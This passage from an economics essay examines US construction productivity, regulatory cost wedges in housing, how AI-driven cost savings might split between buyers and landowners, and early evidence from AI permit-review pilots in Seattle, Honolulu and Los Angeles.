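These difficulties help explain why construction is hard to improve, but they existed in 1950 too. Soil varied just as much when Levitt was building, and houses were just as bulky. There is also little sign that contracting has become more fragmented since then. National accounts count subcontractors' work as a purchased service, and purchased materials and services fell from about 60% of the industry's revenue in the early 1950s to 49% in the late 2010s. Something must have changed around 1970, even if it was only that builders lost a way of avoiding these problems.

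A growing shortage of easy sites could explain the change. Levitt avoided the problem of varied land by buying flat fields and treating them all alike, and such fields became scarcer near large cities as suburbs spread. This fits the timing of the boom and Garcia and Molloy's finding about urban cores. But D'Amico and colleagues find that projects are just as small around Atlanta, which still has plenty of open land. Buyers' taste for individual homes doesn't explain it either. Houses in large developments sell for less than 2% below similar houses nearby, and Potter finds little evidence that demand for variety holds back mass production.

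Another possibility is that builders had already made most of the gains available from a set of inventions. Goldman Sachs notes that most of the main machines on a building site, including bulldozers, cranes and concrete mixers, were already available in the 1950s. Machinery rose from 4% of construction costs in 1948 to 12% in 1968, then slipped to 10% in the 1970s and has stayed there. This explanation fits both the boom and its end better than Potter's does, but it doesn't explain why no new machines followed. One possible reason is that small firms have little to spend on research, so this explanation could partly overlap with that of D'Amico and colleagues.

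Construction productivity is also weak in countries with very different planning systems, which suggests that some of the cause is common to all of them and not specific to the United States. However, Goldman Sachs finds that productivity grew more slowly in countries that tightened regulation more, and that the United States has tightened its land-use rules more than any other large rich economy. The international figures that Goolsbee and Syverson use begin only in 1996, so they can't show whether other countries had a boom like America's before then.

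Goldman Sachs also estimates that tighter regulation has taken about 0.7 points a year off American construction productivity growth since the 1960s, and that delays in approval did the most damage. Technology added 0.8 points a year, compared with 1 to 1.3 points in other industries. The gap between construction and the wider economy is 2.2 points a year, so regulation would explain about a third of it and weaker innovation up to a quarter. If the correction for measurement error since 1990 also holds for earlier years, it would explain another third. These shares are rough, because regulation may itself have reduced innovation, but they make it unlikely that any one cause explains the whole gap.

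### What the record implies for AI

Computers are the closest precedent for AI in construction, and they did little for the industry. The national accounts show no software or research capital in construction before 1970. Builders have since added it faster than the economy as a whole, but their productivity has fallen further behind. Even by 2020, such capital made up only 4.0% of the industry's total, compared with 7.4% for the whole economy, and the amount per worker was about a tenth of that elsewhere. It's therefore hard to know whether software does little for builders or whether they have barely used it.

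Potter's history of building tools describes how drywall replaced plaster, which took far more labour. Power tools, ready-made roof trusses and factory-built windows also spread widely, but construction costs kept rising. AI that produces better drawings in an hour could also fail to lower costs if a dozen subcontractors go on working largely from habit.

The model of D'Amico and colleagues suggests a more promising use of AI. If AI could monitor a hundred small sites, order materials for each and detect mistakes early, a developer could run the hundredth almost as well as the first, which would raise ω in the model. Firms could then grow even while projects stayed small, and they would have more reason to invest in new methods. Small builders could also rent AI tools they could never afford to develop, so firm size would matter less.

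Extending the past trend is a poor way to forecast construction productivity. At 0.2% growth a year, productivity takes about 350 years to double, while at 2% it takes 35. But the trend comes from decades in which no builder had a machine that could do most kinds of site work, so productivity growth could rise sharply if robots learn to do it.

The boom may be a better guide to what such a break would require. Levitt's crews were fast because they did the same job on thousands of nearly identical plots. Machines that can adapt cheaply to each new site might achieve similar gains on scattered plots, without needing permission for a huge development. If the machines also need repetition to keep costs down, they will save the most where one builder can still get approval for thousands of homes, and much less in cities that approve a few at a time.

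## If AI made building cheaper, would buyers or landowners gain?

If robots halved the cost of building a house, the saving could lower the price for buyers or raise the price of land. The outcome depends mainly on whether builders can then build more homes. In many expensive cities the rules stop them, which creates the regulatory wedge between what homes sell for and what they cost to produce.

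### Measuring the regulatory wedge

Glaeser and Gyourko (2025), in *America’s Housing Supply Problem*, estimate the lowest price at which a builder could sell an ordinary home and still make a normal profit. They start with the construction cost of a 2,000-square-foot house of average quality. They then assume that land makes up 20% of the combined cost of land and building, and add 17% for the builder's profit:

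minimum price = (construction cost / 0.8) × 1.17

For a home that costs $240,000 to build, the land adds $60,000 and the minimum price is $351,000. Glaeser and Gyourko compare this minimum with the median home value in each census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood. The table gives the share of tracts where the median home was worth at least 20% more than the minimum.

| Metropolitan area | 2000 | 2023 |
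|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 40% | 93% |
| Miami | 21% | 41% |
| Phoenix | 9% | 30% |
| Dallas | 11% | 24% |
| Detroit | 8% | 3% |

In 1970 the share in Los Angeles was only 5%. For a single home, the gap between the actual and minimum price can be very large. In *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply*, Glaeser and Gyourko (2018) put the price of a typical San Francisco home in 2013 at about $800,000 and its minimum price at about $282,000. Subtracting the cost of the building and the builder's profit from the actual price leaves about $490,000 for the plot, roughly ten times what the minimum-price formula allows for land.

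The weak point of this method is the assumed land share, because a good location could cost more than that even without restrictions. Gyourko and Krimmel (2021), in *The Impact of Local Residential Land Use Restrictions on Land Values*, get around this by comparing two values for the same land. To a homeowner, an extra quarter-acre of garden is worth whatever it adds to the price of the house. To a builder, it is worth whatever a new house on it would earn. If owners could freely divide their plots, they would sell spare land to builders until the two values met, however many people wanted to live there. A lasting gap suggests that something prevents them:

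P = C + qA + Z

P is the price of a new house, C is its construction cost, q is what an extra square foot of land is worth to a homeowner, and A is the area of the plot. Z is the wedge, which economists also call a "zoning tax", although no government collects it.

Gyourko and Krimmel use sales of vacant land between 2013 and 2018 to estimate the zoning tax on a quarter-acre plot. They put it at about $400,000 in San Francisco and between $150,000 and $200,000 in Los Angeles, New York and Seattle, and find no meaningful tax in Dallas, Phoenix or Atlanta. The tax is higher where regulation is stricter, as measured by a survey of local rules that contains no price data.

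Fresh Economic Thinking's *The "zoning tax" is an illusion* rejects this reasoning, arguing that buyers pay mostly for a location, so extra land at the same address is worth less to them than the first piece, with or without zoning. Bet On It's *Does Glaeser Gyourko Rest on a Mistake* defends the method, noting that the builders in this study bought large parcels rather than small pieces of garden. The median parcel was about 3 acres in San Francisco and 10 in Atlanta. The objection is also weaker where a garden has room for a second house, because dividing it would create a second address to sell. But the position of the existing house or the cost of new drains could stop an owner from selling, just as zoning could. The ranking of cities is therefore more reliable than the dollar figures.

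### Who gets the saving

Take a city where the law fixes the number of homes, so that competition between buyers sets the price and construction costs don't affect it. What a builder can pay for a plot is whatever remains after the cost of the building and a normal profit:

land value = sale price − building cost

Suppose a home sells for $1,000,000 and costs $500,000 to build, so the plot is worth $500,000. If AI halves the building cost, a builder who can still get the plot for $500,000 makes an extra $250,000. Rival builders will outbid each other for the land until it costs $750,000 and the extra profit is gone, while the buyer still pays $1,000,000.

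The gain would go to people who own land with permission to build, including builders who bought their plots before costs fell. Most homeowners would gain little from the higher land value, since their houses would still sell for the same price. A tax on land could recover some of the gain for the public. Gyourko (2026), in *Thinking About the Growing Housing Affordability Problem*, proposes taxing land much more heavily than buildings, though mainly to discourage large plots.

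Even in this city, residents would gain something from cheaper building. Rules that limit the number of homes often let owners improve the ones they have, and repairs, extensions and new kitchens would cost less. New houses could also be larger or better for the same price. Some American construction work has already shifted to remodelling, which is less regulated. Homebuilders still employ far fewer people than in 2004, but Glaeser and Gyourko find that growth in remodelling has made up the difference.

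In a city with plenty of land and few restrictions, a home might sell for $350,000, of which $250,000 is the cost of the building. If that cost halves, competition will push the price down to about $225,000, a fall of more than a third. A builder who still charges $350,000 will lose customers to rivals, who can easily get more land and build more homes. Buyers and renters gain, while people who already own homes lose some of their wealth. The fall could take years, because new homes add little to the existing stock, which grew by only 0.64% a year in America in the 2010s.

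Cheaper building might change nothing at first in a city that has lost population. In 2023 the median home was worth less than 80% of the minimum price in 88% of Detroit's census tracts. If an old house sells for $200,000 and a similar new one costs $350,000 to build, cutting the cost to $250,000 still gives builders no reason to start. The cost would have to fall below $200,000 before new homes could push prices down.

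### Cities in between

Most cities fall between these cases. The elasticity of supply, E, is the percentage by which the number of homes increases when prices rise 1% and building costs stay the same. The elasticity of demand, D, is the percentage by which the number of homes people want increases when prices fall 1%.

Suppose that AI saves t dollars on each home and the price, P, falls by x dollars. Buyers gain x, which leaves t − x for landowners. The higher return on land increases the number of homes by a fraction E × (t − x) / P. The lower price increases the number that people want by D × x / P. The two must be equal, so

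x = t × E / (E + D)

The table applies this to a saving of $50,000 on each home, with D set at 1 for illustration.

| Elasticity of supply (E) | Fall in price | Gain to landowners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 0.1 | $4,500 | $45,500 |
| 0.5 | $16,700 | $33,300 |
| 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 3 | $37,500 | $12,500 |
| Unlimited | $50,000 | $0 |

Buyers gain less when demand responds strongly to price. If construction became cheaper in only one city, people would move there and bid prices back up. With E at 1 and D at 3, the price would fall by only $12,500, although the newcomers would also benefit from living there. AI would probably lower building costs in many cities at once, which would give people less reason to move, so more of the saving would reach buyers.

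### The Sun Belt responds less than it did

For decades, Americans priced out of the coastal cities could move to the Sun Belt, the warm, fast-growing states of the South and Southwest. Builders there responded to high prices by adding homes. Glaeser and Gyourko find that this response is now much weaker. In the 1970s, if prices in one Dallas suburb were 10% higher than in another, its housing stock typically grew by about 7 percentage points more over the decade. By the 2010s, the difference was less than one point.

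| Response of suburban building to price | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Phoenix | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Atlanta | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Miami | 0.25 | 0.00 |

These numbers measure where builders put homes within a metropolitan area, so they can't simply replace E in the formula above. They also reflect who lives in each suburb. An attractive suburb may draw richer residents, who are better at blocking new projects, so it would have high prices and less building. Glaeser and Gyourko think land-use regulation is the most natural explanation for the change, but don't test it directly.

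A shortage of space explains little of it. Dallas, Phoenix and Atlanta still have open country around them, and the median Phoenix tract has fewer than 3.5 homes an acre. In the 2010s, a suburb that was 50% denser than another built at most about 2.5% less.

Housing supply in Dallas may be stronger than these figures suggest. The study uses 1970 census tracts, which leave out some of the outer counties where fast-growing cities now build. Gyourko reports that the Dallas area has issued about 50,000 permits a year for single-family homes since 2020, close to its record, while Phoenix has issued about 30,000, half its 2003 peak. In 2024 the median home cost 3.5 times the median income in Dallas and 4.6 times in Phoenix. Buyers in Dallas would therefore probably keep a larger share of any saving from AI than buyers in Phoenix.

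### Do supply constraints explain prices?

*Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth* (Louie, Mondragon and Wieland, 2025) challenges the assumption, made so far in this section, that housing supply is much less flexible in some cities than in others. The paper divides American metropolitan areas into more and less constrained groups, using four standard measures based on terrain, regulation, past building and land's share of home values. Between 2000 and 2020, the same income growth went with the same growth in prices, homes and population in both groups. If supply were less flexible in the constrained group, the same income growth should have raised prices more there and led to fewer new homes. The estimated elasticity of supply was about 1 in both groups.

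In San Francisco, for example, real house prices rose by 2.4% a year while real income per person rose by 2.2%. In Houston, they rose by 1% and 0.83%. Prices slightly outpaced incomes in both cities, so San Francisco's faster income growth could explain its faster price growth without any difference in supply.

The economist Michael Wiebe objects that this reasoning is circular, in a comment quoted in Econlib's *Never Reason From a Population Change*. Louie and colleagues measure demand mainly by a city's total income, which depends on its population. But a city that blocks new homes keeps newcomers out, so the restrictions being studied slow the growth of its total income. Furth raises the same problem and argues for looking only at very large cities.

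Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Response to Furth (2025)*, reject this criticism. They argue that, whatever happened to a constrained city's population, growing demand would still raise prices more and add fewer homes there than in a less constrained city. They get the same result when they use income per person, or when they isolate changes in demand that come from a city's climate or mix of industries.

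Erdmann argues in *GIGO from the San Francisco Fed* that income per person is a flawed measure, because housing shortages push poorer families out of expensive cities and so raise the average income of those who remain. Erdmann accepts that supply now responds similarly across the country, but thinks this is because supply is tight almost everywhere. Most cities restrict flats, and stricter mortgage lending after 2008 cut the building of single-family houses. This explanation fits the slowdown in the Sun Belt, but not the finding by Louie and colleagues of the same pattern between 1980 and 2000, when Sun Belt cities were still building quickly.

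More recent building figures suggest that large differences remain. *Housing Supply Is Not Primarily a Financing Problem* (Peter and Pinto, 2026) compares apartment starts in 2022, after a period of very low interest rates, with the average for 2015 to 2020. Starts more than doubled in many Sun Belt markets but rose by only 13% in Los Angeles and 41% in San Diego. Some of the gap reflects people moving to the Sun Belt during the pandemic, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of supply from those of demand either.

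The two sides disagree more about how housing supply has behaved in the past than about AI. In *Frequently Asked Questions About and Comments On Supply Constraints Do Not Explain* (2025), Louie and colleagues say they would expect a much cheaper building technique to increase the number of homes and lower prices. If the elasticity of supply is about 1 everywhere and D is 1, buyers in San Francisco and Houston would both get about half the saving. If Glaeser and Gyourko are right, buyers in San Francisco would get far less.

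Louie and colleagues have weakened the case for using measures of regulation to predict price growth. But they studied growth, so their results don't rule out that rules helped create the large gap between prices and building costs that already existed on the coast. They also accept that rules can restrict building in particular neighbourhoods. Landowners would therefore probably take a larger share of the saving in Los Angeles than in Dallas, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

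### Richer buyers and scarce locations

The same elasticities show how much house prices would rise if AI made people richer, as Furth expects. If a 1% rise in incomes makes people want 1% more homes at any given price, the price rises by about

1 / (E + D) per cent

With D at 1, the price rises by 1% where the number of homes is fixed and by 0.5% where E is 1. The price doesn't rise where supply is unlimited.

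In the city with the $1,000,000 home, suppose incomes rise by 50% while AI halves the cost of building. The home now sells for $1,500,000, of which the building accounts for $250,000 and the land for $1,250,000, two and a half times its earlier value. A buyer whose income has kept pace needs the same number of years' pay to buy the home, but someone whose income hasn't risen needs 50% more. If growth also raised interest rates, sale prices would rise by less than 50%, but rents could still rise by 50%.

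The effect is likely to be worst for people looking for the cheapest homes. Erdmann points out that a shortage adds a similar amount to the price of every plot in a city. An extra $100,000 doubles the price of a $100,000 home but adds only 10% to a $1 million one.

Louie and colleagues suggest in the February 2026 revision of their paper that richer households may want better homes and locations more than additional homes. AI could make better homes cheaper to build, but it couldn't create more plots in a desirable location, such as beside a particular park.

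### Could location become less valuable?

Landowners would gain less if people cared less about where they lived. Remote work is the best test so far, and it hasn't made housing cheaper overall. Louie and colleagues find that housing demand and prices rose more between 2019 and 2023 in metropolitan areas with more exposure to remote work. Remote workers may live further from the office, but many also want an extra room to work in. The premium on expensive cities also remains. In January 2026, according to Gyourko, the typical home was worth between $900,000 and $1.1 million in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego, compared with $355,000 to $475,000 in the large Sun Belt areas.

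Self-driving cars could have a larger effect by letting people work or sleep on a long commute. The closest precedent is America's interstate highways. In a comment published with Glaeser and Gyourko's paper, the economist Nathaniel Baum-Snow explains that the new roads opened huge areas to housebuilders, often with few land-use rules. Each highway leading out of a central city reduced that city's population by about 14% to 16%. The suburbs then adopted their own restrictions, and cities now build few highways.

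Self-driving cars might start this process again, removing some of the premium on land near the centre and raising the value of land further out. In the most expensive places, they would need to make very long journeys acceptable. Gyourko and Krimmel find that the zoning tax in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Seattle is about as high more than 30 miles from the centre as it is close in. Land further out from New York is cheaper, so a smaller increase in commuting distance could help there.

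New towns could avoid expensive land and existing neighbours, but they would have to attract employers as well as residents. Detroit already has cheap houses, but Gyourko argues that it can't replace Phoenix or Miami for most movers because it has too few good new jobs. Attracting employers would matter less if AI let more people earn a living anywhere, or live without a job. People would still pay to be near their families, good schools and the coast, and of these a new town could provide only the schools.

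## What does waiting for permission to build cost?

Faster permitting would reduce only one part of the regulatory wedge, the cost of getting each project approved. That cost can be high even when approval is certain. A developer who needs a 10% annual return on a $2 million plot has to earn about $200,000 more for every year the plot stands empty. Much of the best evidence comes from Los Angeles, where developers can pay extra for land that already has permission.

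### How Los Angeles approves an apartment building

An apartment building in Los Angeles may need approval from two departments. City Planning judges whether the project suits its surroundings. This review is discretionary, so officials can refuse a project they think unsuitable. Building and Safety checks the drawings against written technical rules and must issue a permit if the drawings comply. A developer can apply to both at once, but usually needs City Planning's approval before Building and Safety will issue the permit.

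Some projects don't go through City Planning. Soltas and Gruber (2026) explain in *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* that projects must go through planning review if they have at least 50 homes or ask for an exception to the zoning rules. So many developers ask for exceptions that about three quarters of projects with 20 to 49 homes are reviewed too. Opponents can appeal to a commission of political appointees, which holds public hearings. California's environmental law requires some form of review for about three quarters of developments with five or more homes, and about one in five of these reviews leads to an appeal.

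*Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply* (Gabriel and Kung, 2024) covers 2,677 apartment projects that received permits between 2010 and 2022. The table shows how much longer approval took for projects that needed each step, after allowing for size and other differences.

| Step | Which projects need it | Basis of decision | Extra approval time |
|---|---|---|---|
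| Site plan review | Those with 50 or more homes | Discretion | 106 days |
| City Planning Commission review | About 7% of projects | Discretion | 193 days |
| Environmental impact report | Those that may do significant environmental harm | Discretion | 504 days |
| Appeal | Those whose planning approval someone challenges | Discretion | No estimate |
| Technical plan check | All | Written rules | Part of every project's approval time |

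Needing any planning approval adds another 197 days. A 60-home building that needs only site plan review therefore takes about 303 days longer to approve than a similar building that needs no planning approval. The reviews may not cause all of this delay, because difficult projects are more likely to need them. Only 28 of the 2,677 projects needed a full environmental impact report, which comes with the longest delay.

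The technical check for a building permit can take longer than the discretionary review for planning approval. The developer of Florence Towne Apartments, a 51-home affordable project in South Los Angeles, applied for planning approval in October 2017 and received it in 119 days. The building permit then took 323 days from application, and construction took another 1,260. In Santa Monica, a separate city nearby, planning approval took an average of 403 days and a building permit took 726 more, according to figures from the research organisation RAND reported in *Santa Monica Housing Approvals Reformed, But Construction Still Slow* (Hall, 2026). Developers probably spend some of that time preparing and correcting detailed drawings.

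Approval took an average of 652 days across the projects Gabriel and Kung studied, but developers could not rely on that average. A quarter of completed projects took less than 2.6 years from first application to occupancy, and another quarter took more than 4.8 years. Size, location, type of review and the other recorded characteristics explained only about a quarter of the variation.

### A market in finished permits

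Some Los Angeles landowners get a complete set of plans approved and then sell the plot with a "ready-to-issue" permit. The buyer can start building immediately, but only to the approved design. These plots make up about a quarter of land sales in some neighbourhoods, and sales across the county reached $353 million in 2024. Most sellers appear to be specialists who buy land to get it approved and resell it.

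A simple comparison of prices would exaggerate the value of a permit. The median approved plot of vacant land was on the market for $71 per square foot, compared with $15 for land without approval, but approved plots also tend to be in denser and more expensive areas. Soltas and Gruber therefore compare listings of the same plot at different times. They used a large language model to read estate agents' descriptions from 1995 to 2024 and identify which plots had permits. Human reviewers agreed with 92% of the vacant plots it labelled as fully approved. The economists then estimated

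log(price) = plot effect + year effect + β × permit + error

The plot effect removes the influence of anything permanent about the land, such as its slope or view, and the year effect removes general movements in prices. β measures how much more the price rose on plots that gained a permit than on plots that didn't. The premium for a permit is e^β − 1, or 50% for vacant land, so a $1 million plot would sell for $1.5 million once approved. The premium averages $48 per square foot of land, but the median is $27.

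This method could still mislead if owners tended to get permits just as their neighbourhoods became more desirable. But prices showed no unusual trend until about two years before approval, when listings also began to mention pending permits. Allowing for price changes within each zip code lowers the premium by only about 6 percentage points.

The premium may pay for more than the permit. The buyer also gets the architect's drawings and some reassurance that the site has no hidden problems. Soltas and Gruber find higher premiums in areas with a greater risk of lead pollution, and calculate that such reassurance could explain up to 40% of the premium. But buyers also have to accept someone else's design, which lowers what they will pay.

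Buyers of approved land are also more likely to finish building within four years of buying the site. About 45% do, compared with an estimated 35% if the same land had come without a permit. This difference is less certain than the price premium because it comes from comparing different plots. Buying approved land also doesn't make the whole process faster, since the seller has already waited for the permit.

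### Waiting and hassle

Soltas and Gruber divide the premium into "pure wait", the cost of delay and of the risk that a project is never finished, and "capitalized hassle", the cost of the work needed to get a permit. In their model, the premium θ is

θ = r / q + c / q

Here r is the annual return a developer requires, q is the chance of getting the permit in any given year, and c is the yearly cost of pursuing it as a fraction of the land's value. The average wait is 1/q years. If developers require a 10% return and wait an average of three years, waiting alone creates a premium of 30%. Spending 5% of the land's value each year on consultants, lawyers and revised plans would add another 15 percentage points.

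The economists used the difference in completion times to estimate how much of the 50% premium comes from waiting. At a discount rate of 10%, the time saved would justify a premium of 27% to 45%, depending on which differences between projects they allow for. Waiting therefore accounts for about half to nine tenths of the 50% premium, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that it explains all of it. If waiting is most of the cost, a city would gain more from deciding faster than from simplifying its forms.

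### Fast cities and slow cities

*Where Is Housing Slow to Build, And Is It Getting Slower?* (D'Amico, Soltas and Wang, 2026) compares 60 American cities using permit records from 2000 to 2025. A typical 20-unit apartment building takes an average of 4.6 years from permit application to completion in slow coastal cities such as Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco. In Raleigh, Orlando and Phoenix it takes two years.

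Permitting explains 30% to 43% of the difference between the slowest and fastest cities, or roughly 9 to 13 months of this 2.6-year gap. Most of the extra time therefore comes after the city has issued the permit. The true share may be higher, because these records start with the permit application, and planning review in Los Angeles can begin years earlier. RAND's *Why Is It So Expensive to Build Affordable Homes in California?* (2025) also finds delays at both stages, with approval taking twice as long in California as in Texas and construction taking 1.5 times as long. During these delays, developers have to keep paying for land, loans, equipment and crews.

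Permitting times for similar projects roughly doubled between 2000 and 2023. A standard apartment project had a 71% chance of approval within six months in 2000, and a 44% chance by 2025. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow to Permit, Slow to Build* reports some improvement since 2023, but also reports that permitting times have risen since 2000 in every region, including the fast-growing South.

Each extra year of permitting time for apartments is associated with 39% higher median rents, and the link remains after allowing for differences in income and population density. But this doesn't prove that delay raises rents. Delay makes building more expensive, which should make land cheaper, yet D'Amico and colleagues find that land is more expensive in cities with slow permitting. One possible explanation is that demand to live in these cities raises rents and land prices, and also causes the delays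 by leading existing residents to obstruct new building through local politics.

### Would faster approval produce more homes?

Gabriel and Kung estimate that if approvals in Los Angeles had been 25% faster and more predictable, housing production would have been between 11.9% and 33% higher over the period they studied. To get the lower figure, they kept the same projects and start dates, cut each approval time by a quarter and left construction times unchanged. Developers would then have finished 8,478 more homes by November 2022 than the 71,532 they completed. Most of the gain comes from shorter average waits, as reducing only the uncertainty would have added 1,545 homes.

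The lower estimate is fairly secure for that period, but it isn't a lasting increase in the rate of building. Finishing the same projects sooner raises the number of homes completed by any given date. After that, the city can complete only as many homes a year as developers start, so the rate stays higher only if they use the time saved to take on more projects.

The higher estimate includes those extra starts. Across the city's 15 council districts, developers started fewer projects after approvals had been slow or unpredictable. From this pattern, Gabriel and Kung estimate that the same 25% improvement would increase starts by 20.9%. They put the combined effect at 33%, slightly below the 35% you get by compounding the two gains.

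This estimate is less certain, because a district that becomes friendlier to housing may approve projects faster and also attract developers for other reasons. Gabriel and Kung control for who the council member is, local incomes and unemployment, but can't rule this out. They also assume that extra building wouldn't change prices or construction costs. If it lowered rents or raised builders' wages, developers would start fewer additional projects.

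### The most that instant approval could save

The premium for approved land can also show how much permitting contributes to the price of a home. In a competitive market, the gap between the price and the construction cost equals the value of the approved land. If land without a permit is worth 100 and a permit adds 50, permitting makes up 50/150, or one third, of the gap:

share of the gap = θ / (1 + θ)

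Soltas and Gruber find that homes in Los Angeles sell, on average across the city, for about 113% more than they cost to build, and that permitting accounts for 36 of those 113 percentage points, or 32% of the gap. The table applies these figures to a $1 million home.

| Part of the price | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 47% | $470,000 |
| Permitting | 17% | $171,000 |
| Land without a permit | 36% | $359,000 |

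Instant, certain and effortless approval could therefore save at most about 17% of the price. That is slightly more than the 16% saved if the $160,000 of site labour in a $1 million house were free. The saving from approval falls to about 13% if builders would need the same architects' and engineers' drawings anyway. It rises to a little over 20% if errors in identifying approved plots have hidden part of the premium, as one of Soltas and Gruber's checks suggests.

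As with cheaper construction, landowners would keep part of this saving. If the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1, buyers would save about $85,000 on the $1 million home. Matching the permitting speed of Raleigh and Fort Worth would be a more realistic goal. Soltas and Gruber estimate that this would save 21% of construction costs, or about 10% of the price, and could raise Los Angeles land prices by as much as 25%.

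The saving also varies widely within the city. Permitting adds about 2% to construction costs in the fifth of neighbourhoods where prices are closest to building costs, and 85% in the fifth where the gap is widest. Even if buyers in those most expensive neighbourhoods received the whole saving, a home would still sell for about 2.6 times its construction cost, because of density limits and demand for a scarce location.

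Even with instant permits, construction would take a long time. In Gabriel and Kung's Los Angeles data, it took an average of 863 days (about 2.4 years), longer than the whole process for a 20-unit building in Phoenix. The Los Angeles projects were larger, averaging 45 homes, but some of the time after the permit goes on inspections and utility connections. Projects that needed a new underground power circuit, for example, took 176 days longer to build.

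Santa Monica has made approval easier by raising height limits and letting staff approve more projects, but construction has not yet increased. According to Hall, people who spoke to RAND complained of inconsistent inspectors and of city departments that make expensive demands late in construction. One developer estimated that a two-month delay at that stage could cost $600,000. The people who spoke to RAND also blamed many stalled projects on the city's 5.6% tax on property sales of $8 million or more, which takes over 30% of the return a developer typically expects.

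## Can AI speed up approvals, or will it multiply objections?

Permits often take months because applications go back and forth between the applicant and the city. Denver accepts only about 37% of applications in the first round, according to Stateline's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026). AI can find many of the missing documents and simple errors before an official sees the drawings. But it can write an objection in minutes, so it may slow approvals where neighbours have a say in the decision.

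### What plan-review software does

An applicant uploads the drawings, usually as a PDF. The software picks out the rooms, windows, dimensions and labels, then compares them with individual sections of the zoning or building code. It lists what passes and what fails, and the applicant can correct the drawings before a human reviewer sees them.

Los Angeles offers a tool of this kind, made by the Sydney company Archistar, to people rebuilding after the wildfires of January 2025. Los Angeles County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026) shows some of its checks. The software checks whether a bedroom has enough glass by matching the room on the floor plan with the windows on the drawing of the outside wall. If the house replaces a similar one, the software also checks that the new height and footprint are no more than 10% larger than the old ones.

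In January 2026 the tool did not cover structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. A design could therefore pass every automated check and still need much more review before getting a permit. Archistar, the vendor, advertises a cut in permit times from 12 months to less than two, or to zero where a city lets the software approve a design by itself. In Los Angeles, human reviewers still make the decision.

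### Seattle's test

The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, completed in June 2026, describes a 2025 test of CivCheck, which uses AI to read drawings and fixed rules to check them. The city tested it on houses, townhouses and other small homes, which come under a simpler code than larger buildings.

Seattle first screens each application to see whether it is complete, then reviews the design against its codes. To test the screening, CivCheck's employees used software to run 34 checks on 29 applications that city staff had already screened by hand. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for sending these applications back, and the software found 48 of them, or 53%. The city reports an accuracy of 87% because it excludes 35 reasons that the pilot's checks did not cover.

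To test the design checks, reviewers examined 57 applications in the usual way and then looked at the software's results. The reviewers and the software agreed on 91.7% of 1,262 checks. In 6.4%, the software passed something the reviewer wanted corrected, an average of more than one missed correction per application. In the other 1.9%, it flagged something the reviewer accepted.

The city then estimated how much time the software could save.

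| Median time | Without software | With the pilot's checks | With much wider checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for completeness | 54.5 days | 29 days | 8 days |
| Review of the design | 161 days | 146 days | 117 days |

Only the first column contains measured times. The others assume that applicants fix every error the software finds. The last column also assumes that the software can do all the screening checks and remove a round of design review, which the pilot did not show. Adding the two stages gives a rough total of 215 days without software, 175 with the pilot's checks and 125 with the wider ones.

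Design review shrinks less because an average of six teams work on each round at the same time, so the round lasts as long as its slowest review:

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, t₆)

If a structural review takes 30 days and a zoning review running at the same time takes 20, software that does the zoning review instantly won't make the approval any faster. Some of Seattle's staff thought complex reviews such as the structural one caused the longest delays, and structural reviewers were the most doubtful that AI could help with their work.

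Unclear rules were another obstacle. CivCheck's employees sometimes struggled to work out which documents each project needed. The software also flagged four applications for lacking a land survey that staff had chosen to waive. One was for work inside an existing basement, which the steep slope outside did not affect. Seattle decided to recommend a larger trial of only the completeness screening.

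Even the pilot's modest checks would cut the total time by about a fifth, close to the 25% reduction that Gabriel and Kung modelled for Los Angeles. Stateline reports that their estimate of the resulting gain in housing production is almost 24% in the version of the study published in August 2026, down from 33% in the earlier version. But the Los Angeles projects were apartment buildings, many of which also needed discretionary approval, and Seattle did not test apartment buildings or discretionary approval.

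### Early results elsewhere

Honolulu already uses CivCheck for real applications. The city and the company say that houses and duplexes now need 1.4 rounds of review instead of 3.4, and that the average time applicants spend in the process has fallen from 73 days to 32.5. The news site Honolulu Civil Beat independently found that the median wait for a new building permit was 2.5 months between August and April, 40% shorter than in the same months a year earlier. This is better evidence that permits have become faster, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because Honolulu replaced its whole permitting system in the same overhaul.

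Denver has so far bought a tool and set a target. In March 2026 its council approved a five-year contract worth about $4.6 million, aiming to raise first-round acceptance from 37% to 80%. Louisville is testing a system with a small group of builders, and the mayor's spokesman says it could cut "avoidable" resubmissions by half or more.

Many more cities are likely to try these tools. A federal housing law enacted in July 2026 creates a fund of $200 million a year for faster local permitting, and the federal housing department is offering up to $3 million in grants for automated code checks. The director of Honolulu's permitting department says applicants account for at least half of the time an application takes. If so, software that helps applicants submit better drawings could save more time than software that only helps officials read the drawings.

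### Rebuilding Los Angeles after the fires

The Eaton and Palisades fires destroyed thousands of buildings in January 2025, and governments responded by making permits much easier to get. According to Los Angeles County's *Rising from the Ashes* (2026), the county let owners rebuild a lost home at about the same size in the same place, offered pre-approved designs and let some designers certify their own plans. It also waived permit fees for owners who had lived in their homes, and introduced the Archistar check. The county says that permits now come three times faster than before the fires. With so many changes at once, it is impossible to say how much of the speedup is due to AI.

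Eighteen months after the fires, few families had a finished home. The county's dashboard covers 6,571 damaged or destroyed properties outside cities such as Los Angeles and Malibu. The table uses the dashboard's rounded figures to estimate how many of these properties had reached each stage by mid-July 2026.

| Stage | Properties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No application yet | about 2,600 | 40% |
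| Application but no permit | about 650 | 10% |
| Permit but no construction | about 1,250 | 19% |
| Under construction | about 1,900 | 29% |
| Rebuilt | 122 | 2% |

Only about a tenth of the properties were between application and permit, and some of those were waiting for the owner to correct the drawings. Pasadena Now's *Altadena Rebuild Sees Surge in Permits, But Review Bottlenecks Persist* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the county had sent back more than 300 sets of plans and issued about 470 permits in the Eaton fire area. Instant approval would have helped the owners waiting for permits, but it would not have directly helped the 19% who had a permit and had not started. It might also have helped some of the 40% who had not applied, since the prospect of a difficult application may have put them off.

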